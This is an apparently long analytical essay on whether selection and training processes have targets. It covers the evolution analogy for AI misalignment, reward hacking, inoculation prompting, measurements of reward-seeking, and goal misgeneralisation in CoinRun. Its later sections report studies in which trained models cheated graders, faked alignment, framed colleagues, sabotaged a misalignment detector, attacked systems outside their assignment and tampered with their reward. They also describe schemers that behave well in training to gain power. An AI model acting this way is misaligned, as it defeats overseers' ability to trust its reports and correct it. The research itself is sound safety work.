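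None of these weightings explains why genes spread. Trees outweigh bacteria, but that doesn't make a mutation spread among trees. The argument about AI requires only that a learning process can reward one thing and produce something that wants another, even when the product understands the process that made it. As another commenter pointed out, the argument doesn't require humans to be evolution's winners.

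### How far short do humans fall?

People who agree on what selection favours can still disagree about whether humans have missed that target, because they also have to decide which humans to judge and what other outcomes were possible.

| Measure | Whom it judges | Verdict on humans |
|---|---|---|
| How many humans there are (Cannell) | the species | enormous success |
| How many descendants people have, compared with how many they could have (TekhneMakre) | individuals | large shortfall |
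| What people want (Soares) | individuals | something other than fitness |

Cannell's figure of more than 10,000 times a typical great ape species is about right as a head count, since there are over eight billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* he used it to argue that any misalignment had little effect. Human brains, he wrote, have done most of the reshaping of the world over the past 10,000 years, and they pursue a rough stand-in for fitness. If the stand-in had been a bad one, all that effort should have left few humans rather than billions.

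TekhneMakre answered that people develop technology for their own reasons, that technology brings power, and that power has so far allowed the population to grow. This is a serious objection, because almost any goal gives people a reason to gain power first. A miser and a philanthropist may both spend their twenties getting rich, and at thirty you couldn't tell them apart by their bank balances. Cannell protested that calling the population boom temporary assumes the disaster in dispute. He is right that the disaster is only a forecast. But TekhneMakre replied that what people want today is a present fact. Those wants are evidence about what people will do when they have more choice.

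Cannell also thought it irrelevant that selection works mainly within species. He argued that much of the innovation in large companies comes from rivalry between employees, but the companies still pursue profit. The comparison is weak because a company, unlike a species, has owners who want profit and accounts that record it. Moreover, shares of a population always add up to 100 per cent, so if everybody doubled their number of children, nobody's share would change. If the criterion is share of the gene pool, only individuals or genes can succeed or fail, not humanity as a whole. Judging the species therefore means giving up TekhneMakre's criterion as well.

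### What people could have done

The shortfall looks huge for individuals. A regular sperm donor can have hundreds of children, so a man who has two when he could have had 200 has missed 99 per cent of the possible number. Yudkowsky and Soares give similar evidence in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that sperm banks have to pay their donors, most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, and birth rates are falling.

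Cannell replied that most individuals in many species never reproduce, and that it makes no difference whether this is because they die young or because they choose not to. TekhneMakre thought the distinction was crucial. Wanting offspring more would not have helped a salmon that a bear ate on the way to its spawning ground, but it obviously would have led many people who use contraception to have more children.

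Sotala questions whether contraception broke a link that had held until then. Foragers long ago limited their families by killing or neglecting infants, and he argues that people have always weighed children against other things. One of his critics replies that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, since it comes after a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. Sotala also dismisses sperm banks as evidence, because none existed while humans were evolving, so selection could not have favoured using them. But the criterion still applies to sperm banks, because a donor's genes become more common in the same way as any other father's, and selection would favour keen donors today.

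TekhneMakre compares a man's life with the life he could have led if he had wanted as many children as possible. But selection acted on genes rather than lives, and perhaps no available set of genes would have given a man that wish without doing more harm than good. Cannell argued that a brain running on 20 watts cannot calculate its fitness and has to rely on simpler drives. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, adds that no genome could reliably give every adult such an abstract goal in every environment. It also suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have distracted our ancestors from the work that led to industry and a larger population.

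One reader didn't believe the last suggestion and asked how anybody could measure such a thing. The number of babies is easy to measure, and the reader judged that humans do far better than chance on it but far worse than the best possible. The reader and the suggestion can both be right, because they compare humans with different alternatives. A childless man misses the target by a lot compared with what he could choose to do tomorrow, but the human genome may hardly miss it compared with the other genomes that selection could have found in the Stone Age. Nobody knows how large the second miss is, because we would have to know what those other genomes would have done.

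### What people want

Soares's evidence is about motives. He asks readers whether they would agree to die if something else used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about genetic fitness would gladly accept. He also asks whether they would give up the enjoyment of beautiful things for a mechanical routine that served their genes better, if they were adjusted to remain just as attractive to mates.

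Cannell answered that some people do pursue fitness hard. Some men donate sperm for little or no pay, and a few have committed crimes to father more children. TekhneMakre agreed that such cases exist but thought they were very rare. When Cannell mentioned Elon Musk, TekhneMakre asked how many more children Musk could have had by donating sperm. TekhneMakre himself felt revulsion at the thought of a humanity made up of copies of himself.

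Wanting children is also not the same as wanting to spread one's genes. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any, so the other 78 per cent either had children or wanted them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a future treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules, making the child immune to disease but otherwise unchanged. They expect most parents would be delighted.

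*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that people who say humans have missed natural selection's target confuse the gene with the molecule. Biologists use "gene" both for a stretch of DNA and for a unit of heredity, and the paper argues that selection acts on the unit of heredity. If selection acted on the DNA itself, animals would fill their cells with spare copies of their genomes, which would take almost no resources. They don't, and human red blood cells even get rid of their nuclei. If selection favours passing on traits, parents who want children like themselves want something close to what it favours.

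This is right about selection in the past. But DNA and heritable traits have occurred together throughout the history of animals, so we can't tell from that history whether a child without DNA would hit the target. If the new molecules could pass on traits to grandchildren, the treatment would look like a change of storage medium. If they couldn't, the child's traits would end with the child, and the parents would have missed whether the target was DNA or heritable traits. Yudkowsky and Soares do not specify whether the molecules could pass on traits.

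Humans can fail to want fitness and still have high fitness, just as a dandelion, which wants nothing, may spread its genes better than its neighbours. Motives still matter because the argument from evolution is about what a capable product of selection will go on to pursue.

### Have both sides retrofitted?

Cannell and TekhneMakre mostly agree about the facts. Both accept that humans are numerous, that few people try to maximise their descendants, and that human drives are stand-ins for fitness that worked well in the past. Cannell even called it "true but uninteresting" that individual humans do not optimise for fitness.

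Cannell does worse on a test for retrofitting. He said any reasonable measure would show success, and challenged his critics to name a better one by which humans score badly. Share of the gene pool, judged against what people could have achieved, is such a measure. He did not derive his own measure from an account of what made genes spread, and, as the case of gene A shows, numbers can rise and then collapse while selection continues unchanged.

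TekhneMakre's criterion passes because it comes from a general account of inheritance that applies equally to moths and bacteria. But that account doesn't include his standard for success. Selection depends on how a gene does against its rivals, not against the best life its carrier could have led. He needs a separate reason to compare people with that ideal, and his reason was that the comparison shows what they are trying to do. That is a good reason if you are interested in motives, but it makes the second measure evidence for the third.

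Judging evolution's success by whether creatures consciously want fitness would be badly retrofitted. Every other animal fails that standard too, because no other animal has the concept of fitness. Soares's stronger point is that humans now understand what selection favoured and still haven't adopted it as their goal. That is true of humans whatever target we assign to selection.

### What TekhneMakre kept

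By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had separated two things that people call evolution. "General Evolution" is the tendency of any pattern that copies itself well to become common. A "Lineage Evolution" is the line of selection that led from the first living thing to one present species. He attributed nearly all the design work behind humans to their Lineage Evolution, and thought General Evolution was so weak that it makes little sense to call anything aligned or misaligned with it.

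Cannell still maintained that evolution has a direction and that this direction is its utility function. He argued that if you could predict each genome's fitness, you could compress a record of all the DNA that has ever existed into a much shorter description, which is impossible with random sequences. TekhneMakre did not deny that evolution optimises, but replied that a program that searches for fast chip layouts also optimises, and it has no preferences about the rest of the world.

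TekhneMakre kept the claim of selection-misalignment, that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce a planner that pursues another. He expected such a planner to trample on the first thing once circumstances change. He also kept the comparison with AI, but applied it to the standards that developers and training code use day to day to decide which changes to keep, rather than to everything humanity would ultimately want.

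The weak point of this version is the word "another". TekhneMakre says the planner's goal must not "look like" what the process selected for, but caring for one's children looks a lot like spreading one's genes. Anyone who applies his definition still has to decide how much resemblance is enough for two goals to count as the same.

### The argument since 2025

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, concluded in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) that the evolution of humans is not a great analogy for the development of human-level AI. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes his alternative analogy, in which an intelligent designer called Ev sets up humanity's starting conditions and then goes away for 100,000 years. According to that post, the danger comes from a learning process that runs for a long time without close supervision.

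The story of Ev avoids the dispute over whether natural selection has a target, because Ev is a designer, and a designer can have intentions before anyone sees the result. But someone has to invent those intentions, because we can't learn them from the history of real humans. The story can explain how an unsupervised process might go wrong, but it is not an observed case of one that did.

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution again in their book, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, to argue against the intuition that if we keep selecting AIs for friendly responses, we will get friendly AIs. Soares gave a version of the ice cream example on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but it no longer does now that people can make Oreos and Doritos. He expects an AI's helpfulness today to diverge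 from what its makers want in a similar way.

This example requires only the premise that a taste for sugar spread because it led to nourishing food, so it doesn't depend on gene share or head counts. Biologists can investigate that premise because it is a claim about causes. Whether a biscuit counts as a miss depends on whether we take the target to be nourishment or sweetness, and the frog and the pellet involved a similar choice.

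*The Evolution Argument Sucks* attacks the use of the analogy more broadly. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, its author points out, but nobody should estimate the casualties of a war in progress from that fact when there are direct reports. The author thinks the same about AI: whatever the analogy was worth in 2005, experiments on real systems are now much better evidence. The post also objects that evolution produces genomes, whereas a training run produces something more like an individual brain. (Pope made a related complaint in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, where he attributes humanity's sudden rise to causes peculiar to evolution.)

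Some readers thought that the post made too much of evolution's lack of goals. One wrote that gradient descent has no goals either, and that the people who start a training run are like an alien who seeded the Earth with its first replicator. Another said that evolution was only evidence for a more general argument, that you can know a system scores well in training without knowing how it does so or what it will do elsewhere. A third preferred to compare AI training with how a person's values develop from the brain's reward system during a single lifetime.

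The post's author accepts the weakest version of the argument, that a selection process can produce something with goals other than satisfying the selection criterion as well as possible. Sotala accepts a similar version, but rejects the idea that the record shows AIs will swerve catastrophically by default. That is a sensible position. The aggressive hens are a clearer case of a miss than humans are, since the farmer wanted more eggs before choosing the first hen, but they show only that selection can miss what the breeder intended. Humans are the only natural example of a product that understands the criterion and pursues something else, and one example tells us very little about how often this happens.

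## What is the training of a neural network searching for?

Three targets exist before training produces a result: the written objective, which is the loss or reward function; the designers' intended goal; and the effective criterion, which is the property of the network's behaviour that the updates in fact strengthen. The three can differ even when everything runs as programmed, so writing the objective before the search begins may not rule out retrofitting.

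### Three targets for one tutor

Suppose a school wants a program that gets pupils to understand fractions. The training code gives the program a reward of 1 if the pupil answers the next question correctly and 0 otherwise. To save memory, the code discards every conversation longer than ten minutes before it calculates the updates. Training could produce any of three tutors.

| Tutor's method | Pupils who pass a test a month later | Next question right | Next question right, within ten minutes |
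|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why each step works | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| Drills similar questions at length | 50% | 95% | 10% |
| Gives a quick rule to copy | 40% | 85% | 85% |

The columns of figures measure, in order, the intended goal, the written objective and the effective criterion. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, discarding a conversation has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, so the updates favour right answers that come quickly. If training produces the tutor with the quick rule, it meets the effective criterion but misses the written objective by 10 percentage points and the intended goal by 40.

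We can work out each of these targets without seeing the finished tutor. Quick right answers are a fair standard because we can also use them to score the two tutors that training did not produce. Defining the effective criterion as whatever the finished tutor does would bring retrofitting back.

The gap between the first two columns is familiar. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, points out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. The school wants right answers mostly because they tend to accompany understanding, but the code rewards them as if they were the goal. This can lead to reward hacking, which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), defines as the case in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance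 on the true reward. The paper calls a stand-in unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The school's reward is hackable, because replacing the explaining tutor with the drilling one raises the reward from 70 to 95 per cent and lowers the pass rate from 80 to 50.

### What one update does

Take a network that chooses between two actions, A and B, by giving them scores *a* and *b*. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

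P(A) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The network happens to choose A and the reward is 1. A policy-gradient method, one of the main kinds of reinforcement learning, then makes the following calculation:

1. It works out how fast the logarithm of P(A) would rise if each score rose. The answer is 1 − P(A) = 0.5 for *a*, and −P(B) = −0.5 for *b*.
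2. It multiplies both numbers by the reward, 1, and by a step size, here 0.1. This gives 0.05 and −0.05.
3. It adds the results to the scores, so that *a* = 0.05 and *b* = −0.05. P(A) is now 1 / (1 + e^−0.1), or about 0.525.

If the reward had been 0, nothing would have changed, and if it had been −1, P(A) would have fallen to about 0.475. In a real network the scores depend on many parameters, and the method adjusts all of them in the same way.

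The reward enters only at the second step, as a multiplier. The network does not receive it as an input. The calculation does not require the network to represent reward, let alone want it, but it does not rule out either possibility. If the network chose A because it predicted that A would please the grader, the update strengthens whatever produced that prediction.

An action also has to happen before a reward can strengthen it. Suppose the reward function gives a third action, C, a reward of 1,000, but the network chooses C only once in a million tries. In a training run of 100,000 tries, there is a 90 per cent chance that C never occurs. If it never occurs, its reward has no effect on the updates, even though the written objective ranks C far above A and B.

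### "Reward is not the optimization target"

In 2022 many people who worried about AI expected a sufficiently clever system to want reward itself and to seize control of whatever supplied it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that this does not follow from how training works. He called a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward when it must choose between getting reward and completing the task.

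Turner imagines someone who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the AI is dealing with rubbish, so the updates strengthen its routines for spotting rubbish and picking it up. Later the AI learns what the button does. Turner thinks it would have no reason to seize the button, because pressing it would train the AI to care about buttons, and less rubbish would end up in bins.

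Textbooks contain theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms find the policy with the most reward. Turner replied that these guarantees require conditions that do not hold in the real world, where an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. He added that if the theorems applied to people, anyone would eventually learn to cross the world to take the most rewarding drug.

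An obvious objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner's answer was that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If a system earns reward only by reaching a goal, and that goal is the one red thing in its surroundings, then training selects equally for going to red things. By Sober's distinction this doesn't follow, since the colour may have no effect on the reward. But Turner's conclusion still holds, because a system that wants reward, one that wants to reach the goal and one that wants red objects would all do the same thing in training, so updates based on reward would not favour any of them.

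He also used evolution as a counterexample to the rule that selecting for X produces something that pursues X. One counterexample is enough to refute the rule, and even Cannell accepted the facts behind this one.

The essayist Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*. He is right about some of them, such as a program that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest. Turner said the same about AIXI, a theoretical design of this type. In 2023 he added a note that restricted his essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the world.

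Part of the disagreement comes from assuming that training has a single target. A training algorithm can increase reward while the policy it produces aims at something else. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states that an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes its learning, and notes that once training stops, the system still acts but reward no longer changes it.

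The most damaging reply is that language models differ from Turner's AI, which starts out thinking about rubbish and learns about the button late. A language model has read many descriptions of rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so training may be able to strengthen thoughts about reward from the first update. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed this case, and he has since said that it makes him less sceptical. His central point still holds, because showing that a particular system wants reward still requires evidence about that system.

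### How the updates depart from the written objective

The tutor's training departed from its written objective because the code discarded some of the data. Many methods also compare each attempt's reward with the average for several attempts at the same task. If one attempt in four succeeds, its reward of 1 is well above the average of 0.25, and the update makes that behaviour more likely. If all four succeed, each reward equals the average and nothing changes. The same behaviour with the same reward therefore has a large effect early in training and almost none later. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) uses this to explain why a model stopped changing once it had begun to cheat on every coding problem.

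Developers often penalise a model for straying from its original behaviour. This penalty, called regularisation, can change what the model learns as well as how fast it learns. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained a model to solve programming problems with and without such a penalty. It learned to cheat at similar rates either way. With the penalty, however, it more often described an honest attempt in its written reasoning and then cheated anyway. A plausible explanation is that honest-looking reasoning stayed closer to the original model's and so was penalised less. They compared only a few runs and did not claim to have established the effect.

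The optimisation method also affects which solution training reaches when several have the same loss. Suppose a program estimates a parcel's weight as *a* times the reading on one scale plus *b* times the reading on another, and throughout training both scales show the true weight. The loss is the squared error, which is zero whenever *a* + *b* = 1. Because the readings always match, gradient descent changes *a* and *b* by equal amounts. If both start at 0, both end at 0.5, but if *a* starts at 0.8 and *b* at 0, they end at 0.9 and 0.1.

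Both programs have a perfect training loss. Then the second scale breaks and shows 0 for a 10-kilogram parcel, and one program estimates 5 kilograms while the other estimates 9. The training loss cannot rank them, because it adds up errors only on parcels from before the scale broke. We could apply the same formula to the new parcel, but somebody would have to supply the right answer. As with the fish farm's two rules, the old answers fit "the true weight" and "whatever the second scale shows" equally well, and if the rule is "whatever the second scale shows", the right answer is now 0. The people who built the program would reject that answer, but they would be relying on their intention rather than the loss.

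### Permission to cheat

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to exploit its graders. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained it to do this. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not in programming.

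The researchers then changed the instructions that accompanied the training tasks. Misalignment elsewhere fell sharply when they told the model that exploiting the grader was acceptable, and rose when they strictly forbade it. Anthropic calls the permissive version inoculation prompting, and theorizes that a model given permission to cheat does not learn to connect cheating with wrongdoing in general.

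Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result on an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 103 programming problems whose tests they deliberately made wrong. They trained the model five times with each set of instructions and averaged ten measures of misalignment, such as deceiving users and framing a colleague. Models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had permission also cheated, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

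Permission to cheat does more than retrofit the target so that cheating no longer counts as a miss, because a purpose stated during training can change what training produces. The researchers measured misalignment with the same tests in every condition, and cheating on programming problems was not among them. The instructions changed the trained model because they were part of the input whenever the model chose an action, and each update strengthened that action in that context. If somebody had announced only after training that cheating had been the aim all along, every parameter would have stayed the same, and only people's description of the training would have changed.

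But stating a purpose early is not enough to make it effective. Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented articles and other documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers, then ran the same reinforcement learning without the permissive instructions. The model had accepted the idea by every test of its opinions, defending reward hacking in debates and approving of its own cheating. Yet after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 over four runs, worse than models that had read no such documents did over five. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five, the actual division gives the largest difference, so the result would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

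The same technique worked for a link that the model did not already have. When the invented documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, the model became much more likely to reason that way after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that their documents could add a new association but were too few to override the older one between cheating and badness, which the model had learned from far more text. They tested only one model in one environment, and a larger or better set of documents might override the older association.

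Permission to cheat does not always help either. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models and found that cheating led to some serious misalignment, but inconsistently. One small model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials, while others hardly changed. When they compared six versions of the instructions on one small model, permission brought no clear improvement. They suspect that weaker models associate cheating with immorality less strongly than Claude does, which would leave little of that association for permission to undo.

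### Does reward become the goal?

A model can cheat out of habit, without thinking about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests whether a model is pursuing the grader's approval by changing what the model believes about the grader. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other these preferences are swapped. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

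| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | broke promise 40% | broke promise 24% | 16 points |
| Late | broke promise 87% | broke promise 9% | 78 points |

The models were snapshots from a capabilities-only training run for OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that the public used. In tests of coding style, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during the run, though the size of the increase varied between tests. The method also gave a sensible result on a separate model trained to cheat. The grader's supposed preferences shifted that model's coding style by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

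This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about what the grader rewards, even though no single update requires it. It does not quite meet Turner's definition, because a model that breaks its promise still finishes the task. One example in the team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, comes closer. A user asked for an odd number, stray text suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4, which earned the supposed reward but failed the task. The researchers picked this example by hand.

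In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model attacked computer systems outside its assignment to score well, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The original model never made unauthorised attacks. However, the trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign that it was sabotaging research or planning for reward beyond the current task.

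So this model looks much more like a reward optimiser than Turner expected, at least when a grader is in view. Unlike the model in Anthropic's earlier study, it did not sabotage research. Both models had learned to cheat in Anthropic's environments, so knowing that a training process rewarded cheating is not enough to predict which kind of misalignment it will produce.

### Many motives with one training record

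Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, who work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a general account of this problem in December 2025, the behavioural selection model. It treats the patterns of thought inside an AI as the candidates. To predict which patterns will survive, we ask which of them lead to actions that cause training to keep them. Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, lists three kinds of motive that do well by this standard:

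- Fitness-seekers want reward, or want to influence the AI's behaviour after training, for its own sake.
- Schemers want something else in the long run, and behave well in training so as to gain the power to pursue it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims, such as passing a particular sort of test or flattering the user, that happened to pay off in training.

Three apprentices might be equally diligent during a trial year for different reasons. One wants the job, another wants the keys to the safe, and the third has picked up habits that this manager happens to like. The manager cannot tell from their work records which is which. The difference appears only after the trial, when the one who wanted the keys already has them.

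Like the propensity view of fitness, the model avoids the circularity of "the survival of the fittest", because we can work out from the training set-up what a pattern would do and how training would respond. But we cannot tell apart motives that lead to the same actions this way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several related things an AI might come to want, and that some of the others are at least as plausible.

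More training may not separate a good motive from a bad one. The usual remedy is to add cases in which the two lead to different actions, but a model that wants to please its grader can do whatever the new cases reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that such a model might learn only that "the grader wants alignment and I want to please the grader", which may not help where there is no clear grader. The paper takes today's reward-seekers to be mostly sincere, in that they want the approval itself and have no further plan.

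Which motive is most likely depends on what was in the network before reinforcement learning started. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from the text it reads, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. This fits the effect of permission fairly well. Someone who exploits a test with permission is being cooperative, while someone who does it against orders is cheating and may well be dishonest about other things. The failure of Jose and Stastny's documents is harder to explain this way, unless the older association was too strong for the documents to overcome.

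Mallen concedes that the behavioural selection model leaves out what an AI concludes when it reflects on its own aims, which may matter more than selection. He also expects AIs to influence one another's motives once they have better memories and can communicate more effectively, much as culture has shaped what people want. An AI influenced in these ways could end up with a goal that no training update strengthened, and nobody could find that goal by studying the training run alone.

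## Does goal misgeneralisation survive the objection?

Most of goal misgeneralisation survives the objection. A trained system can stay competent in a new situation and still do something its designers did not want. The standard example is an agent that ran past the coin its designers wanted it to collect. People can establish that this happened without choosing a target to fit the result. The objection does defeat the stronger claim that training had already singled out the designers' goal.

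### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and touching it ended the game. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

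"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also describes a series of agents trained with the coin placed at random in different shares of the levels. A run counted as goal misgeneralisation if the agent missed the coin and reached the end, and as a capability failure if it died or got stuck. Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and larger shares reduced it further.

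An agent that ignores coins will still hit some by accident, so the researchers estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. The agent trained only with coins at the right-hand end missed them less often than that, which might mean that it sought coins a little. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reported an advantage of 3.63 per cent for a similar agent, but described it as plausible that the agent had only learned to avoid monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the point more directly by repeating the experiment with an invisible coin. The agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it was probably hitting coins by chance. They also found that an agent seeks coins anywhere in a level if its training coins are spread over the rightmost fifth.

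A competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that breaks down. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside a bot that knew the order. When they swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it, although it could observe that its rewards were negative. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck.

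### What the definitions assume

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement learning as occurring when an agent earns little reward in a changed environment "because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". In their terms, the intended objective is the training reward, and the behavioural objective is the reward that the agent appears to optimise.

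By giving the training reward that name, they assume that the designers wanted exactly what the code rewarded. They also need a reward function that extends beyond training, because an agent can earn little reward in a changed environment only if the function assigns scores there. The training run never computed any of those scores.

Shah and colleagues' definition covers any learning system. A model is capable of a task if someone could quickly get it to do the task well, for example with a better prompt or a little extra training. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without such help. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if, in a new setting, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal instead. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want it.

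Shah and colleagues say that the intended goal is "given by" the scoring function used in training, so they too apply that function outside the training data. Elsewhere in the paper they separate the designers' wishes from the formula meant to capture them, but their definition treats them as the same. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines goal misgeneralisation by intention, without reference to the reward. Under its definition, the system's behaviour in a new situation competently advances some high-level goal, but not the intended one.

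None of these definitions lets researchers choose the intended goal after seeing the result. But researchers do infer the behavioural objective from what the agent did, and any behaviour maximises some reward. "It pursues a different goal" would then be true of every agent that fails, even one that only twitches. Shah and colleagues guard against this by requiring the model to do almost as well as possible on some non-trivial task.

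Langosco and colleagues tested a prediction about the CoinRun agent, which might have learned either to run right or to run to the wall at the end of the level. They built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall, and all 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept running right. The hypothesis that it had learned to run right came from the earlier levels and correctly predicted what happened in the new ones, so it is more than a redescription of what they had already seen.

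The same experiment shows how loosely the word "goal" fits such a system. The training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. So the actor behaved as if the goal was to go right, and the critic as if it was to reach the wall, although the code gave the reward for reaching the coin.

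### Did they train it to go right?

In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, so getting it meant running there. A bystander with a complete record of the levels, the agent's moves and its rewards could equally say that the researchers trained it to get the coin or that they trained it to go right. If they trained it to go right, the agent still did what it was trained to do when the coin was moved. As in the fish farm example, two rules fit every case so far but give different results in the next one.

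Two claims survive the objection. In the new levels, the agent does not do what its designers wanted, since they can tell us they wanted it to get the coin. It also stays competent, since it keeps dodging enemies and reaching the end, and we can check that without deciding what anyone trained it for. But the claim that the training record alone singled out the coin does not survive.

The original papers do not rely on that claim. Langosco and colleagues write that CoinRun and their mazes do not fully specify how rewards depend on the situation, so the agent will go wrong unless the learning method happens to favour the intended behaviour. They compare this with the ambiguity in inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Shah and colleagues likewise conclude that the feedback was correct but consistent with several goals.

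They also give an example simple enough to calculate. An assistant learns to book flights by finding weights that reproduce the past choices of a customer, Alice. Her real weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant learns +1, −5 and +2. The first three rows below show a choice from the training data, and the last two show a new choice made up in the same style.

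| Flight | Score by Alice's weights | Score by the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training: cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Training: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Training: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| New: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Alice's weights and the assistant's weights both rank the non-stop flight highest in training. Given the new choice, Alice would take the cheap daytime flight, but the assistant books the expensive one at night. That flight scores 8 lower than the daytime one on her weights, though it scores highest on the assistant's. Her past booking does not show which weights are hers, but she has preferences whether or not anybody can infer them from it, so there is a fact about whether the assistant got it wrong.

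### Does the written reward settle the matter?

An obvious answer to the bystander is that the code rewards the agent for collecting the coin, not for going right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls the CoinRun goal correctly specified because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. The code existed before the result, and it would reward the agent for collecting a coin anywhere in the level. The case is stronger still for one of the mazes that Langosco and colleagues used, where a mouse learned to go to the upper right corner because its cheese was always there. The original version of that game placed the cheese at random, so the rule that rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese, wherever it is, predates the experiment.

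The answer works as long as we only want a standard for judging the agent. To see where it stops working, suppose the training code has two versions. One rewards the agent for touching the coin, and the other rewards it for reaching the right-hand end of the level. During training the agent always does both at the same moment, so both versions give the same rewards. If we run each version with the same starting parameters and the same random numbers, every update will be the same, and the two runs will end with identical networks.

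When the coin moves, the agent runs past it. The table shows what the agent misses, depending on the code and on what the designers wanted.

| | Designers want the coin | Designers want the agent to reach the end |
|---|---|---|
| Code pays for the coin | misses the written objective and the intended goal | misses only the written objective |
| Code pays for reaching the end | misses only the intended goal | misses neither |

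The same network gets four different verdicts, and none is retrofitted, since the code and the designers' wishes were both in place before the test. But the line of code that separates the top row from the bottom one had no effect on the network, so it cannot explain why the agent runs to the right. "They trained it to get the coin, and it learned to go right instead" can only mean that the code would have rewarded the agent for reaching a coin placed elsewhere, that no training level had a coin elsewhere, and that the trained agent goes right, even though it sounds like an account of something that went wrong inside the training.

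Seeking coins and running right led to the same reward in training, so the updates could not favour either. This answers someone who might use Sober's distinction to argue that there was selection for touching the coin, because the coin triggered the reward. The same answer applies to Turner's red goal.

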